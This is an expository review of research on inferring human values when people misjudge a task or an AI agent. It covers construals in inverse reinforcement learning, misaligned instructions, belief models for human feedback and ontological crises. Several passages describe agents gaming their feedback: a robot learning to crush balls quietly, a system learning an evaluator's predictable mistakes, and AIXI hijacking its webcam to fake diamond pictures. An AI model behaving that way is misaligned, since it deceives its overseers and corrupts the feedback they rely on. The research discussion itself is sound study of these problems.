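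The instructions also gave participants nearly the whole joint model in words. They explained that notches can be hard to see, that walkers may not be paying attention to them, and that a walker always picks the preferred goal if it seems accessible. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone's construal after a researcher tells them what that person might be missing, but not that they would think of it themselves. Even with this help, 30 per cent got the hard case wrong.

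### Do concepts have to come first?

In the position paper *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. They point out that a follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton both talk about "motion" but mean such different things that they would struggle to agree on what physics should investigate. Similarly, a young child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and that child may find it hard to agree on how to share the juice fairly.

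An AI system could use the word "pedestrian" correctly in conversation and still have a different concept from its user's. The paper borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and nothing the speaker does will settle which. Training the system on people's rankings of its behaviour may not fix such a mismatch, because nobody knows how that feedback changes the system's concepts.

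The juice example supports only part of this argument. The child and the adult may both want equal shares, in which case their values already match and the missing concept stops them from applying those values together. That is a serious problem, but it isn't evidence that people must agree on concepts before their values can match.

Shapiro and Shachter's theorem also counts against the strong version of the claim. The passenger and the car don't share concepts, but her ratings translate between them well enough for perfect alignment. Such a translation may be hard to get, but it is less demanding than sharing concepts.

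The joint model infers the reward and the construal together, rather than concepts first, and uses each to help infer the other. In the mazes, the walker's one visit to the pink goal reveals a preference, which reveals that the walker was missing the notches elsewhere. The machine keeps its own accurate map and represents the walker's construal separately. A good assistant should do the same, because if it shared Alice's picture of the city, it couldn't tell her that the building is unlocked.

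The concepts in the position paper also differ greatly from those in the mazes. Alice knows what an unlocked building is but has failed to notice one. T̃ can describe her mistake because it covers the same squares as T and differs only in where some actions lead. It couldn't describe an Aristotelian's idea of motion, or any other concept that needs states the machine doesn't have.

The evidence does support the weaker claim that a machine can badly misread what people want if it ignores how they see a task. As an example of how this could matter in ordinary life, Rane and colleagues describe people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A system that assumed they knew would conclude that they weren't interested.

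### Different explanations for the same behaviour

Even a machine that knows exactly how someone sees a task can't always recover her reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour alone determines a reward only up to a *potential*, an arbitrary number h(s) attached to each state. As Rawat and Rust write it, every reward of the form

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ h(s′) · p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

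produces the same behaviour as the true reward r, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Whatever bonus someone gets for entering a state, she pays back when she leaves.

The bonus does no harm until the environment changes. Let γ be 0.9, and let h be 5 in the gap and 0 everywhere else. The learned reward then adds 4.5 for stepping into the gap and subtracts 5 on the next step. After discounting, the two cancel exactly. If someone bricks up the gap, the agent can no longer enter it, but the learned reward still adds 4.5 for trying. With a penalty of 1 per step, the agent can gain 3.5 every time it walks into the bricks.

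Watching people in more than one environment can help identify their reward. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if their dynamics differ sufficiently. Another solution is to find an action whose reward is already known. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero and measured the other rewards relative to it.

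These solutions assume the observer knows the dynamics that people plan with. If those dynamics may leave something out, the observer has to infer what is missing as well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from its behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints if the researcher's model leaves out some states. For example, the café walker's supposed dislike of gaps is really a belief that the learned reward has absorbed.

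Sometimes, though, a construal affects behavior in ways that are hard to mistake for a preference. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, on a small grid with traffic cones and parked cars. They then tried to explain 100 of its drives without assuming any inattention, by fitting a bonus for driving on ice, a further bonus for ice between cones, the driver's randomness and its discount rate. Even the best fit was poor. The inattentive driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes never reached its destination. This is encouraging, but they tried only a few kinds of reward. A reward with a separate value for each square and action would have been much more flexible in fitting the drives.

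Banerjee and colleagues also ran the inference in the other direction, assuming the reward and estimating what drivers tend to ignore. On the grid, they simulated 1,000 drivers and recovered the tendency to overlook ice or cones fairly well. The same tendency for parked cars was harder to recover, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them anyway and the bias rarely affects their behavior. In a more realistic simulator with traffic recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, about 12 minutes of driving, again by simulated drivers, was enough to estimate three attentional biases. They leave inferring rewards and biases together for future work.

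A more direct approach is to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, return to the robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop. They model the probability of a demonstration τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability. If it is zero, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

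Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It then says, for example, that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or only showed them what it had learned (−0.016). These differences were statistically significant but small. The researchers had also told everyone in advance to care about all four features, and made sure the robot always named the right one. The study therefore tested whether a reminder improves demonstrations. It did not test whether the robot can tell if people with their own preferences have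 overlooked a feature or don't care about it.

The test for what to ask would probably miss the woman at the wall, because she walks round every time. Under Merker and colleagues' method, the robot would take that consistency as a sign that she was avoiding the gap on purpose, and it wouldn't ask her about it.

### Where the possible construals come from

All of these methods choose from a list that somebody supplied. Rane and colleagues' joint model had two construals, one with notches and one without, and they acknowledge that such a simple hard-coded model would clearly be insufficient in the real world. The list grows quickly with the number of objects in a scene. With 15 vehicles, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets to attend to. In the Waymo scenes, Banerjee and colleagues kept the list manageable by assuming that a driver attends to exactly one vehicle. They also specified in advance the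 three biases that could affect which vehicle the driver attends to.

Merker and colleagues added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to the table as distractions, and used a language model, GPT-5.2, to narrow the list of eight features to those a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This saves people from answering pointless questions, but it would also remove the grandmother's bowl before the robot could ask about it. The language model also only filtered features that the researchers had already written. None of these methods can discover that someone is thinking in terms the designer never considered. They also deal with how people see the task, and a person can be just as wrong about what the machine will do.

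In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it. This requires no list of construals. On simulated robot tasks, the model inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. Researchers don't have to specify in advance why people behave as they do, but the people the model is later used on must behave like those in the examples. To interpret the woman's walk correctly, the model would need training data from people who had missed a gap, and someone would have had to find out what those people really wanted.

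## Instructions and feedback from people who misjudge the agent

Someone who asks a household robot for tea has some idea of how the robot will make it. If she is wrong about that, she may not mention something she wants because she expects to get it without asking. Similarly, someone who rates a robot's work can only rate what she believes the robot did. Both people may know exactly what they value and still mislead the robot.

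### A cup of tea

Mechergui and Sreedharan study mistaken instructions in a simple kind of planning, where every action's outcome is certain. A situation is a set of true facts, called *fluents*. Each action has preconditions, a set of facts it makes true, and a set of facts it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions after which every fact in the goal is true.

Their account has four parts:

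- The robot's model (Dᴿ, Iᴿ) describes what its actions really do and how things stand at the start.
- The user's belief about that model (Dᴴ, Iᴴ) may be wrong on both points.
- The stated goal Gᴴ is what she asks for.
- The true goal G\* contains everything in Gᴴ and possibly more.

The stated goal is *misaligned* if the robot could carry out some plan that achieves Gᴴ but not all of G\*.

In their example, the user asks for tea, and the robot makes it with the nearest leaves, poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. To add some detail, suppose she believes the only tea in the kitchen is the good tea on the top shelf. Every way of making tea she can imagine uses good leaves, so she doesn't mention them. Her stated goal is {tea}, but her true goal is {tea, good leaves}.

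The robot could ask its user whether tea is all she wants, but Mechergui and Sreedharan expect such questions to fail. Nobody would think to mention that tea needs water, because nobody imagines making it any other way. She could easily answer a specific question, such as whether she would mind tea without water, but the robot can't ask about everything.

They therefore assume that she also describes a plan that she thinks the robot could follow, and that this plan would achieve her true goal if her beliefs were correct. She tells the robot to fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. But the robot can still work out how she expects the plan to end:

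{tea, good leaves, ladder by the cupboard, ladder climbed}.

Everything in her true goal must be in this set. If the robot can find its own way to make the whole set true, it can go ahead without asking her. The method can also prevent side effects that she never thought about. For example, she expects the vase in the hall to be intact afterwards, so if "vase intact" is one of the fluents, it belongs in the set.

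### Choosing what to ask

This robot can't make the whole set true, so it has to ask about individual facts. It stops if she needs something that it can't achieve, either alone or together with the other facts she has confirmed. It also stops once it can achieve everything that she hasn't ruled out. It ranks its questions by

V_Q(f) = p(f) · V(yes) + (1 − p(f)) · V(no),

where p(f) is the probability that fact f is part of her true goal. V(yes) and V(no) estimate how certain the robot would be, after each answer, about whether it can satisfy her.

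Suppose the robot has an arm that extends to the top shelf. It should first ask whether she needs it to climb the ladder, because her answer determines whether it can achieve her goal. If she says yes, her goal is impossible. If she says no, the robot can achieve everything else in the set. It then makes tea with the good leaves and also leaves the ladder by the cupboard, which she never wanted. When her goal is possible, the algorithm guarantees at least what she wants, but it sometimes adds things that serve no purpose for her.

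To estimate p(f), the robot looks for parts of her plan that the stated goal doesn't explain:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β · |C(πᴴ) − C(π\*_f)|).

C counts actions, πᴴ is her plan, and π\*_f is the shortest plan, according to her beliefs, that achieves the stated goal and f. The number β sets how closely her plan should match the shortest one.

Suppose that she did know about the poor leaves. She could then have asked for tea in two actions, but she described five. A goal of tea with good leaves requires all five, so "good leaves" gets a score of 1. Tea with the ladder by the cupboard requires only four, so with β = 1 the ladder's position gets a score of e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

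If she thinks the good leaves are the only ones, though, this clue is useless. The shortest way to make any tea then takes five actions, and all three extra facts get a score of 1. If she omitted a condition because she thought every plan would satisfy it, her plan doesn't help the robot identify it. The robot still reaches an acceptable result, since the scores affect only the order of its questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan simplify V in their earlier summary of the method by assuming that the robot can achieve each fact independently of the others. They acknowledge that this assumption is often false, but it too affects only the order of the questions.

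The algorithm is *complete*, meaning that it finds a plan for the true goal whenever one exists. In the worst case, it asks about every fact in the expected outcome. Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that the problem is at least as hard as ordinary planning, which can become intractable as the number of facts grows. In their proof, the user thinks that the robot has a single action that achieves her goal immediately. To find out whether it can satisfy her, the robot must solve the original planning problem.

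They tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. They created the stated goal by deleting one condition from each problem's goal, and the user's mistaken beliefs by deleting some preconditions and some effects that make conditions false.

| Domain | Extra facts in the expected outcome | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 3–8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 |
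| Driving lorries | 21–26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Running lifts | 24–25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Delivering packages | 12–13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Planetary rovers | 42–69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

In just over half the problems, the robot could achieve the whole expected outcome, so it asked no questions. In the others, it often asked about most of the extra facts. People might tolerate seven questions about blocks, but 29 questions about a rover would probably annoy them.

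A program stood in for human users and answered every question correctly. The deletions created users who mostly overestimated the robot, and the robot knew exactly what each user believed. The guarantee would not hold if the robot were wrong about these beliefs. For example, if it thought a user believed the leaves on the top shelf were ordinary, "good leaves" wouldn't be in the expected outcome, and the robot would never ask about them.

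### The two switches

People who write reward functions also rely on their beliefs about the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, represent what a person wants as limits on how often the agent visits certain states. For example, she might require the agent to reach a goal and never enter a forbidden area. She accepts a reward function if, according to her beliefs, every policy it could produce would meet these expectations.

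In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has confused the two, so any reward function she accepts will make the agent press the wrong switch. The researchers conclude that it may be meaningless to search for her one "true" reward function.

This conclusion depends on her being unable to reward outcomes. In their formalism, rewards attach to actions, and the agent can't act after it reaches either end state, so she can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward function would work under her beliefs and in reality. The example is therefore better evidence for rewarding outcomes instead of actions than for giving up on a shared reward function.

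Their algorithm again takes the user's beliefs as known. It works out which policies would be best under her reward function if she were right about the agent. She accepts all of these policies, so none of them visits a forbidden state, and all of them visit every state she needs the agent to reach. This leaves a list of possible forbidden states and a list of possible required states, and the agent asks about those that conflict with what it can really do.

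In small grid worlds, the agent asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and always met the expectations. A simplified version of *inverse reward design*, which treats the written reward as evidence of the intended one, violated about one to six expectations on average. The comparison favours the new method, because only it could ask questions, and the answers were always correct.

### Rating what a robot seems to have done

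The same difficulty affects training on people's ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and some evaluators rewarded this wrong behaviour because they thought the hand was holding the ball.

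Lang and Forré's theory separates what happened from what the evaluator believes happened. Suppose she thinks about behaviour in terms of a set of features. Her *ontology*, in their use of the word, is a function λ that gives the true strength of each feature in a behaviour ξ. Her values R give a number for how much she likes each feature. The behaviour's real worth to her is

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)ᵢ · Rᵢ.

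But she sees only an observation o, such as a video, from which she forms a belief ε(o) about the strength of each feature. Her rating is therefore

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)ᵢ · Rᵢ.

Suppose a person rating videos of a robot gives 1 point to a video of its hand in front of a ball. If she believes the hand is holding the ball, she has shown that she values grasping. If she realises the hand is only in front of the ball, she must like that position for some reason. The robot should learn to grasp in the first case and to hover in the second, but it can't tell the two cases apart from the rating alone.

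Lang and Forré propose giving the robot a *human belief model* of the person who rates it. The model specifies her features, her ontology, her beliefs about each observation and the range of values she might have, leaving only her actual values unknown. The robot can then interpret her rating as a judgement of the behaviour she thought she saw.

### What ideal ratings leave open

Even if the belief model is correct and her ratings are perfectly consistent, they may not determine her values. Consider a hand that either grasps a ball gently or crushes it, with two features and invented numbers:

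| | Grasped | Crushed |
|---|---|---|
| *True features (the matrix Λ)* | | |
| Hand stays idle | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle grasp | 1 | 0 |
| Crushing grasp | 1 | 1 |
| *Believed features (the matrix E)* | | |
| Silent video of either grasp | 1 | 0.5 |

The two grasps look the same on the silent video, so she thinks there is an even chance that the ball was crushed. If she values a grasp at 10 and a crushed ball at −8, she rates the video at 10 − 4 = 6.

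The robot tries to infer her values from the rating of 6. But values of 10 − c for a grasp and −8 + 2c for a crushed ball produce the same rating for any c. At c = 0, a gentle grasp is worth 10 and a crushing one 2, while at c = 8 these values are reversed. The robot therefore can't learn which grasp she prefers from ratings of this video, no matter how many it receives.

Lang and Forré prove that the remaining *ambiguity* about the worth of behaviours is exactly

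Λ(ker E ∩ V).

Here V is the set of values that the belief model allows. The *kernel* of E, written ker E, contains every change to her values that leaves all her ratings the same. Λ converts those changes into changes in each behaviour's worth. In the example, the kernel contains multiples of (−1, 2), which raise the worth of a crushing grasp by as much as they lower the worth of a gentle one.

One more clip can remove the ambiguity. Suppose she watches one with sound and hears the ball crack, so her belief is (1, 1), and she rates the clip 2. The robot can now solve two equations, R₁ + 0.5R₂ = 6 and R₁ + R₂ = 2, to get R₁ = 10 and R₂ = −8.

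Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no ambiguity remains. This holds whenever the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of her believed feature lists. The gentle grasp, for instance, is (1, 0) = 2 · (1, 0.5) − (1, 1), so its worth is 2 · 6 − 2 = 10. The robot can calculate this even though she never saw a grasp that she knew to be gentle. Her beliefs can be inaccurate, as long as they are varied enough and the robot knows what they are.

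Designers can also reduce ambiguity by restricting V, but a wrong restriction produces a wrong answer. If they assume she doesn't care about crushed balls, the silent video alone gives a single solution, in which both grasps are worth 6.

People often compare two behaviours instead of rating each one. Lang and Forré show that, under a mild technical condition, ideal comparisons determine everything that ratings would except a constant added to the worth of every behaviour. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

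Ordinary training on human feedback ignores the difference between λ and ε. In the example, it would treat both silent grasps, gentle and crushing, as worth 6, so the robot would have no reason to be gentle. It would treat a crushing grasp with an audible crack as worth only 2, so the robot would have a reason to crush balls quietly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for systems that people train to answer questions, and expects a capable system to learn an evaluator's predictable mistakes and give the answers she would accept.

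One alternative is to ask people only about behaviour that they understand. This is enough when Lang and Forré's condition for completeness holds, meaning that the behaviours people understand are varied enough to determine the worth of the others. Someone who understands only idle hands and gentle grasps would give the robot no information about crushed balls.

### Belief models that are only roughly right

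Nobody can list all of an evaluator's features or say exactly what she believes about every video, and even a small error can matter. Suppose she thinks the silent grasp had only a one-in-four chance of crushing the ball. She then rates the video at 8, but a robot that still assumes an even chance will infer values of 14 and −12 instead of 10 and −8. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which the learner's own beliefs about hidden states are wrong. This adds a term to the error in the learned reward, on top of the usual error from limited data, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't be enough to remove it.

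Lang and Forré therefore look for belief models that can replace the exact one. A model *covers* the exact one if, for any values the human evaluator might have, it can reproduce both her ratings and the real worth of every behaviour. They prove that a model does this if and only if a single linear translation from its features to hers works both for what the robot did and for what she believes it did.

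Suppose the robot's model has separate features for the pressure of its left and right fingers, while she thinks only about whether the ball is crushed, and "crushed" is the average of the two pressures. If the model represents her belief about the silent video as (1, 0.5, 0.5), that representation translates to her own belief of (1, 0.5). In the model's features, her values are 10 for a grasp and −4 for each pressure, which give her rating of 6 and the crushing grasp's real worth of 2. The robot doesn't need to use her concepts, as long as someone has built a model that translates to them.

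The extra feature also creates ambiguity. If she always believes that the two pressures are equal, designers can't tell from her ratings whether she dislikes pressure from the left finger, the right or both. They could show her more varied clips or restrict the model to values that treat both fingers alike. The restriction is harmless here because her true values do treat them alike.

Lang and Forré's example uses a similar restriction. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button, and the evaluator can't see the vertical positions. She values an arrangement the same when it is rotated or reflected. A model that assumes this symmetry covers her true model and leaves no ambiguity. Without that assumption, the model also allows pressing the button to have a positive value in one position and an equal negative value in the mirror image, and these cancel out in every rating. More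 flexible models are more likely to cover the true one, but they also tend to leave more ambiguity.

Lang and Forré prove that if a model is complete and covers the true one, any values in it that fit her ratings will give the correct worth of every behaviour. The robot doesn't need to identify her features. A covering model can always fit ideal ratings, so a model that fails to fit them doesn't cover hers. But a good fit doesn't prove that a model covers hers, just as a robot arm may misunderstand a push even when its features explain it.

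They then propose building covering models from *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots. A foundation model's internal numbers would serve as a huge list of features. They are hopeful because researchers use tools called *sparse autoencoders* to translate a language model's internal numbers linearly into features that people can interpret.

They present this part as a preliminary proposal, without experiments to support it. The proposal requires the model's features to translate linearly to the evaluator's. It also requires a representation of what she *believes* she saw, which must translate to her features in the same way. Research on sparse autoencoders offers some support for the first requirement but very little for the second. A model might represent a crushed ball well and still be poor at predicting who would notice it. Completeness could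 also be difficult to achieve, since a model with thousands of features may need very varied feedback to remove the ambiguity.

### Bias or different concepts?

Suppose someone gives 6 points to a silent grasp that crushed the ball. She may have been unsure what happened, as in the earlier example. She might instead have assumed that the ball was crushed, which makes the grasp worth 2 to her, and added 4 points because the hand looked competent. Or perhaps she values any grasp at 6 and doesn't mind crushed balls.

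In Lang and Forré's formula, beliefs and values appear only multiplied together, so doubling the strength of all a person's beliefs and halving all her values leaves her ratings unchanged. If both are unknown, the robot can't recover either from ratings alone.

A mismatch of concepts can also look exactly like a bias. Let d be the process that turns a person's values into feedback, and let τ be a reversible translation from the agent's description of the world to hers. For any utility U written in the agent's frame, define

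d′(U) = d(U ∘ τ⁻¹).

The process d′ produces the same feedback as d, but it treats the user as someone who values things in the agent's terms and reasons strangely about them. A user who praises a hacked camera's picture of a diamond might have no concept of the hack, or she might value the real diamond but be biased towards pretty pictures. A better model of her psychology therefore doesn't remove the need for translation, because a sufficiently detailed model of her biases would have to contain the translation.

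Mechergui and Sreedharan avoid the problem by making assumptions about nearly everything except the goal: the user and the robot share the same list of fluents, the robot knows what the user believes, and the user reasons correctly from those beliefs and answers questions accurately. Under these assumptions, any mismatch must come from the user's mistaken beliefs about the robot. They mention earlier methods that could relax the assumption of a shared vocabulary, but their guarantee doesn't cover a user who thinks in different terms or plans badly.

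Lang and Forré allow the person and the robot to have different concepts, but their method requires a belief model that is correct or covers the correct one. They also assume that ratings are sums of beliefs times values. A bias that fits neither assumption, such as giving extra points to a hand that looks competent, will affect the values the robot infers.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether anyone can identify a user's bias from behaviour. It studies people who learn more from feedback they like than from feedback they don't. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards, so the paper proposes intervening rather than only observing.

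An intervention could help with the crushed ball. Suppose the designers told the evaluator what had happened before she rated the silent video:

| Explanation for the original rating | Told nothing | Told the ball was crushed | Told the ball was unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was unsure what happened | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| She assumed the ball was crushed and added 4 points | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| She doesn't mind crushed balls | 6 | 6 | 6 |

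The three explanations now predict different ratings, but only if her bias stays the same when she gets more information. If she adds points only when nobody has told her what happened, her ratings will be identical to those of someone who was merely unsure.

She must also understand what the designers tell her. If they give her only the pressure in newtons and she doesn't know how much a ball can withstand, she may keep giving it 6 points however much she cares about the damage.

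## Keeping a goal fixed when the agent's model of the world changes

An agent's designers state its goal in the terms of one model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model with different terms, the goal may no longer apply to anything the agent represents.

When an agent's model of the world changes, its goal may depend on things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. He imagines an agent with a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The utility function U : O₀ → ℝ gives a number to every state of the old model O₀ but to no state of the new model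 O₁, so the agent can't calculate which plan is best.

Designers could prevent the crisis by never letting the agent change its model, but de Blanc thinks such an agent wouldn't be very powerful. They could also define the goal over percepts, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same whatever the model. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

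### De Blanc's translation procedure

De Blanc instead looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function that people wrote for a model they understood. He works with *finite state models*, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and that state produces a sensor reading. Any of these steps can involve chance.

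In a model with n states, each action x has an n × n matrix Tˣ. Each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has the same actions and sensors throughout, so two models can differ only in their hidden states and in how those states behave.

The translation relies on a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state s, it gives a probability φ(o | s) to every old state o. The new state's utility is then an average over the old states that it might correspond to:

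U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U(o).

De Blanc's formula has the same form as Shapiro and Shachter's reward, which averages the user's utility over the situations that a reading might correspond to. Shapiro and Shachter get the probabilities from the user's beliefs, while de Blanc has to get them from the agent's old and new models alone.

He requires φ to depend only on how the models behave, so the names of the states make no difference. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, or nearly so if their structures are nearly the same. To find such a map, he adds a second one from the old model to the new, called φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. He then looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other best.

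One way to test a pair of translations between the old and new models is to translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back. The translated prediction should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings.

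De Blanc measures disagreement with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

This is zero if the two are identical, and it is large if q gives a low probability to something that p considers likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best maps minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

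(The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because his printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit.)

### The long corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end. Its sensors tell it whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

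De Blanc searched for the maps by *hill climbing*, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck in several places, so he ran it 10 times and kept the best result.

| New square | Corresponding old square | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

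The agent therefore walks to the right end of the longer corridor, which de Blanc considers the most plausible answer. He could just about accept an agent that stopped one step short, but he would find any other result counterintuitive.

The map is still a compromise. In the new model, an agent that steps right from the middle square is certain to reach square 4. In the old model, the middle square corresponds to square 2 or 3, so the same step leads to square 3 or 4. Translating that result back with de Blanc's numbers gives a 36 per cent chance of square 4, a 50 per cent chance of the right end and a 14 per cent chance of not having moved. No pair of maps could remove the error completely, because the old corridor is one step too short.

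De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. In his matrices, this is true of the old squares, which all return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but not of the new corridor's middle square, which has only a 0.28 chance. The translation still preserves the goal, because the goal concerns an end of the corridor, and the agent has a sensor for the ends.

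De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, that it covers only one class of models, and that it is too slow for large ones. A single transition matrix for a world with 20 yes-or-no features would have about 1.1 trillion entries. He also leaves open what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous.

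De Blanc also raises a deeper difficulty, which is that his method treats doubt about which model is correct separately from doubt about the state of the world. One could instead put every possibility into a single large model, have people assign utilities to some of its states, and ask the agent to generalise to the rest. De Blanc doesn't say how the agent should generalise, but he suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

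One proposal is for the programmers to write a utility function for one model and translate it for a family of other models before they switch the agent on. This protects the goal only if the agent never needs a model from outside that family.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, presents a harder test, which is to design an agent with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to settle disputes about human values.

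This goal still presents two difficulties. One is an *unknown substrate*. The designers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of. They can define carbon as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and protons as made of quarks, but quarks may be made of something nobody has discovered. The other is an *unknown representation*. Designers who know exactly what a diamond is may still not know where to find diamonds in the agent's model. Solving one difficulty wouldn't solve the other, since a perfect theory of physics doesn't make an opaque model readable, and even a perfectly readable model can be wrong about physics.

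AIXI illustrates the problem of representation. It considers every computer program that might be producing its sensor readings. The best of these programs may contain a detailed model of every atom nearby, but there is no general rule for finding that model inside the program. The designers understand only the program's output, which is a prediction of what the agent's webcam will record. If they ask for webcam pictures of diamonds, the agent can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

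Arbital isolates the problem of substrate by describing a variant of the agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each atom in its model has a label for its element and a list of its bonds, so a short program can count the diamonds. But the real universe obeys quantum physics. The simplest explanation available to this agent is that it lives in a classical universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer.

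*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a diamond-making system that accepts nuclear physics but still looks for carbon atoms as basic objects. Nuclear physics has no such basic objects, so every outcome under that theory has zero utility. Suppose the system gives nuclear physics a probability of 999,999 in a million. Filling a warehouse with real diamonds then adds nothing to its score, so it instead takes an action that would make one tiny diamond under the remaining one-in-a-million hypothesis.

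A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings to think about flight and atoms to think about chemistry. It could lose track of diamonds merely by finding a more efficient way to represent them. According to Arbital, this is likely to happen long before discovering new physics causes the same problem.

### Finding the diamonds again

Even if the designers wrote today's physics into the agent, the next discovery could cause the same failure, since physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century.

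A more flexible approach restricts the agent to models that people can read, such as *dynamic Bayesian networks*, which represent variables and how they influence one another over time. Designers could then refer to "the cause of this picture of a diamond", which has no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. However, the network that predicts best might work by simulating another program, and the representation of diamonds would again be hidden inside that program.

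If the model is readable, the designers could describe what to search for in it. They could describe carbon, for example, as a thing made of six each of three smaller parts and bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The search could run again whenever the model changed. Like de Blanc's method, this relies on structure, but it only has to recognise one kind of object instead of matching two entire models. The designers must still guess how a future model will represent that object, and the search may find several things that fit.

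Designers could give the agent labelled examples instead of a description of diamonds. Soares suggests that when a system infers a better model of the world, it could reinterpret its old training examples and attach the labels to whatever they refer to in the new model. This looks promising because the recorded sensor data doesn't change when the model does. But Soares thinks new insights are needed before anyone can state the idea formally. For example, the system would have to work out which level of its model a label refers to, since a photograph of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the light and the camera.

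Arbital also describes a stranger objection, which it calls Christiano's hack. A very advanced agent might conclude that a distant superintelligence is probably simulating it. That superintelligence could then decide what the most probable cause of the agent's sensor data is.

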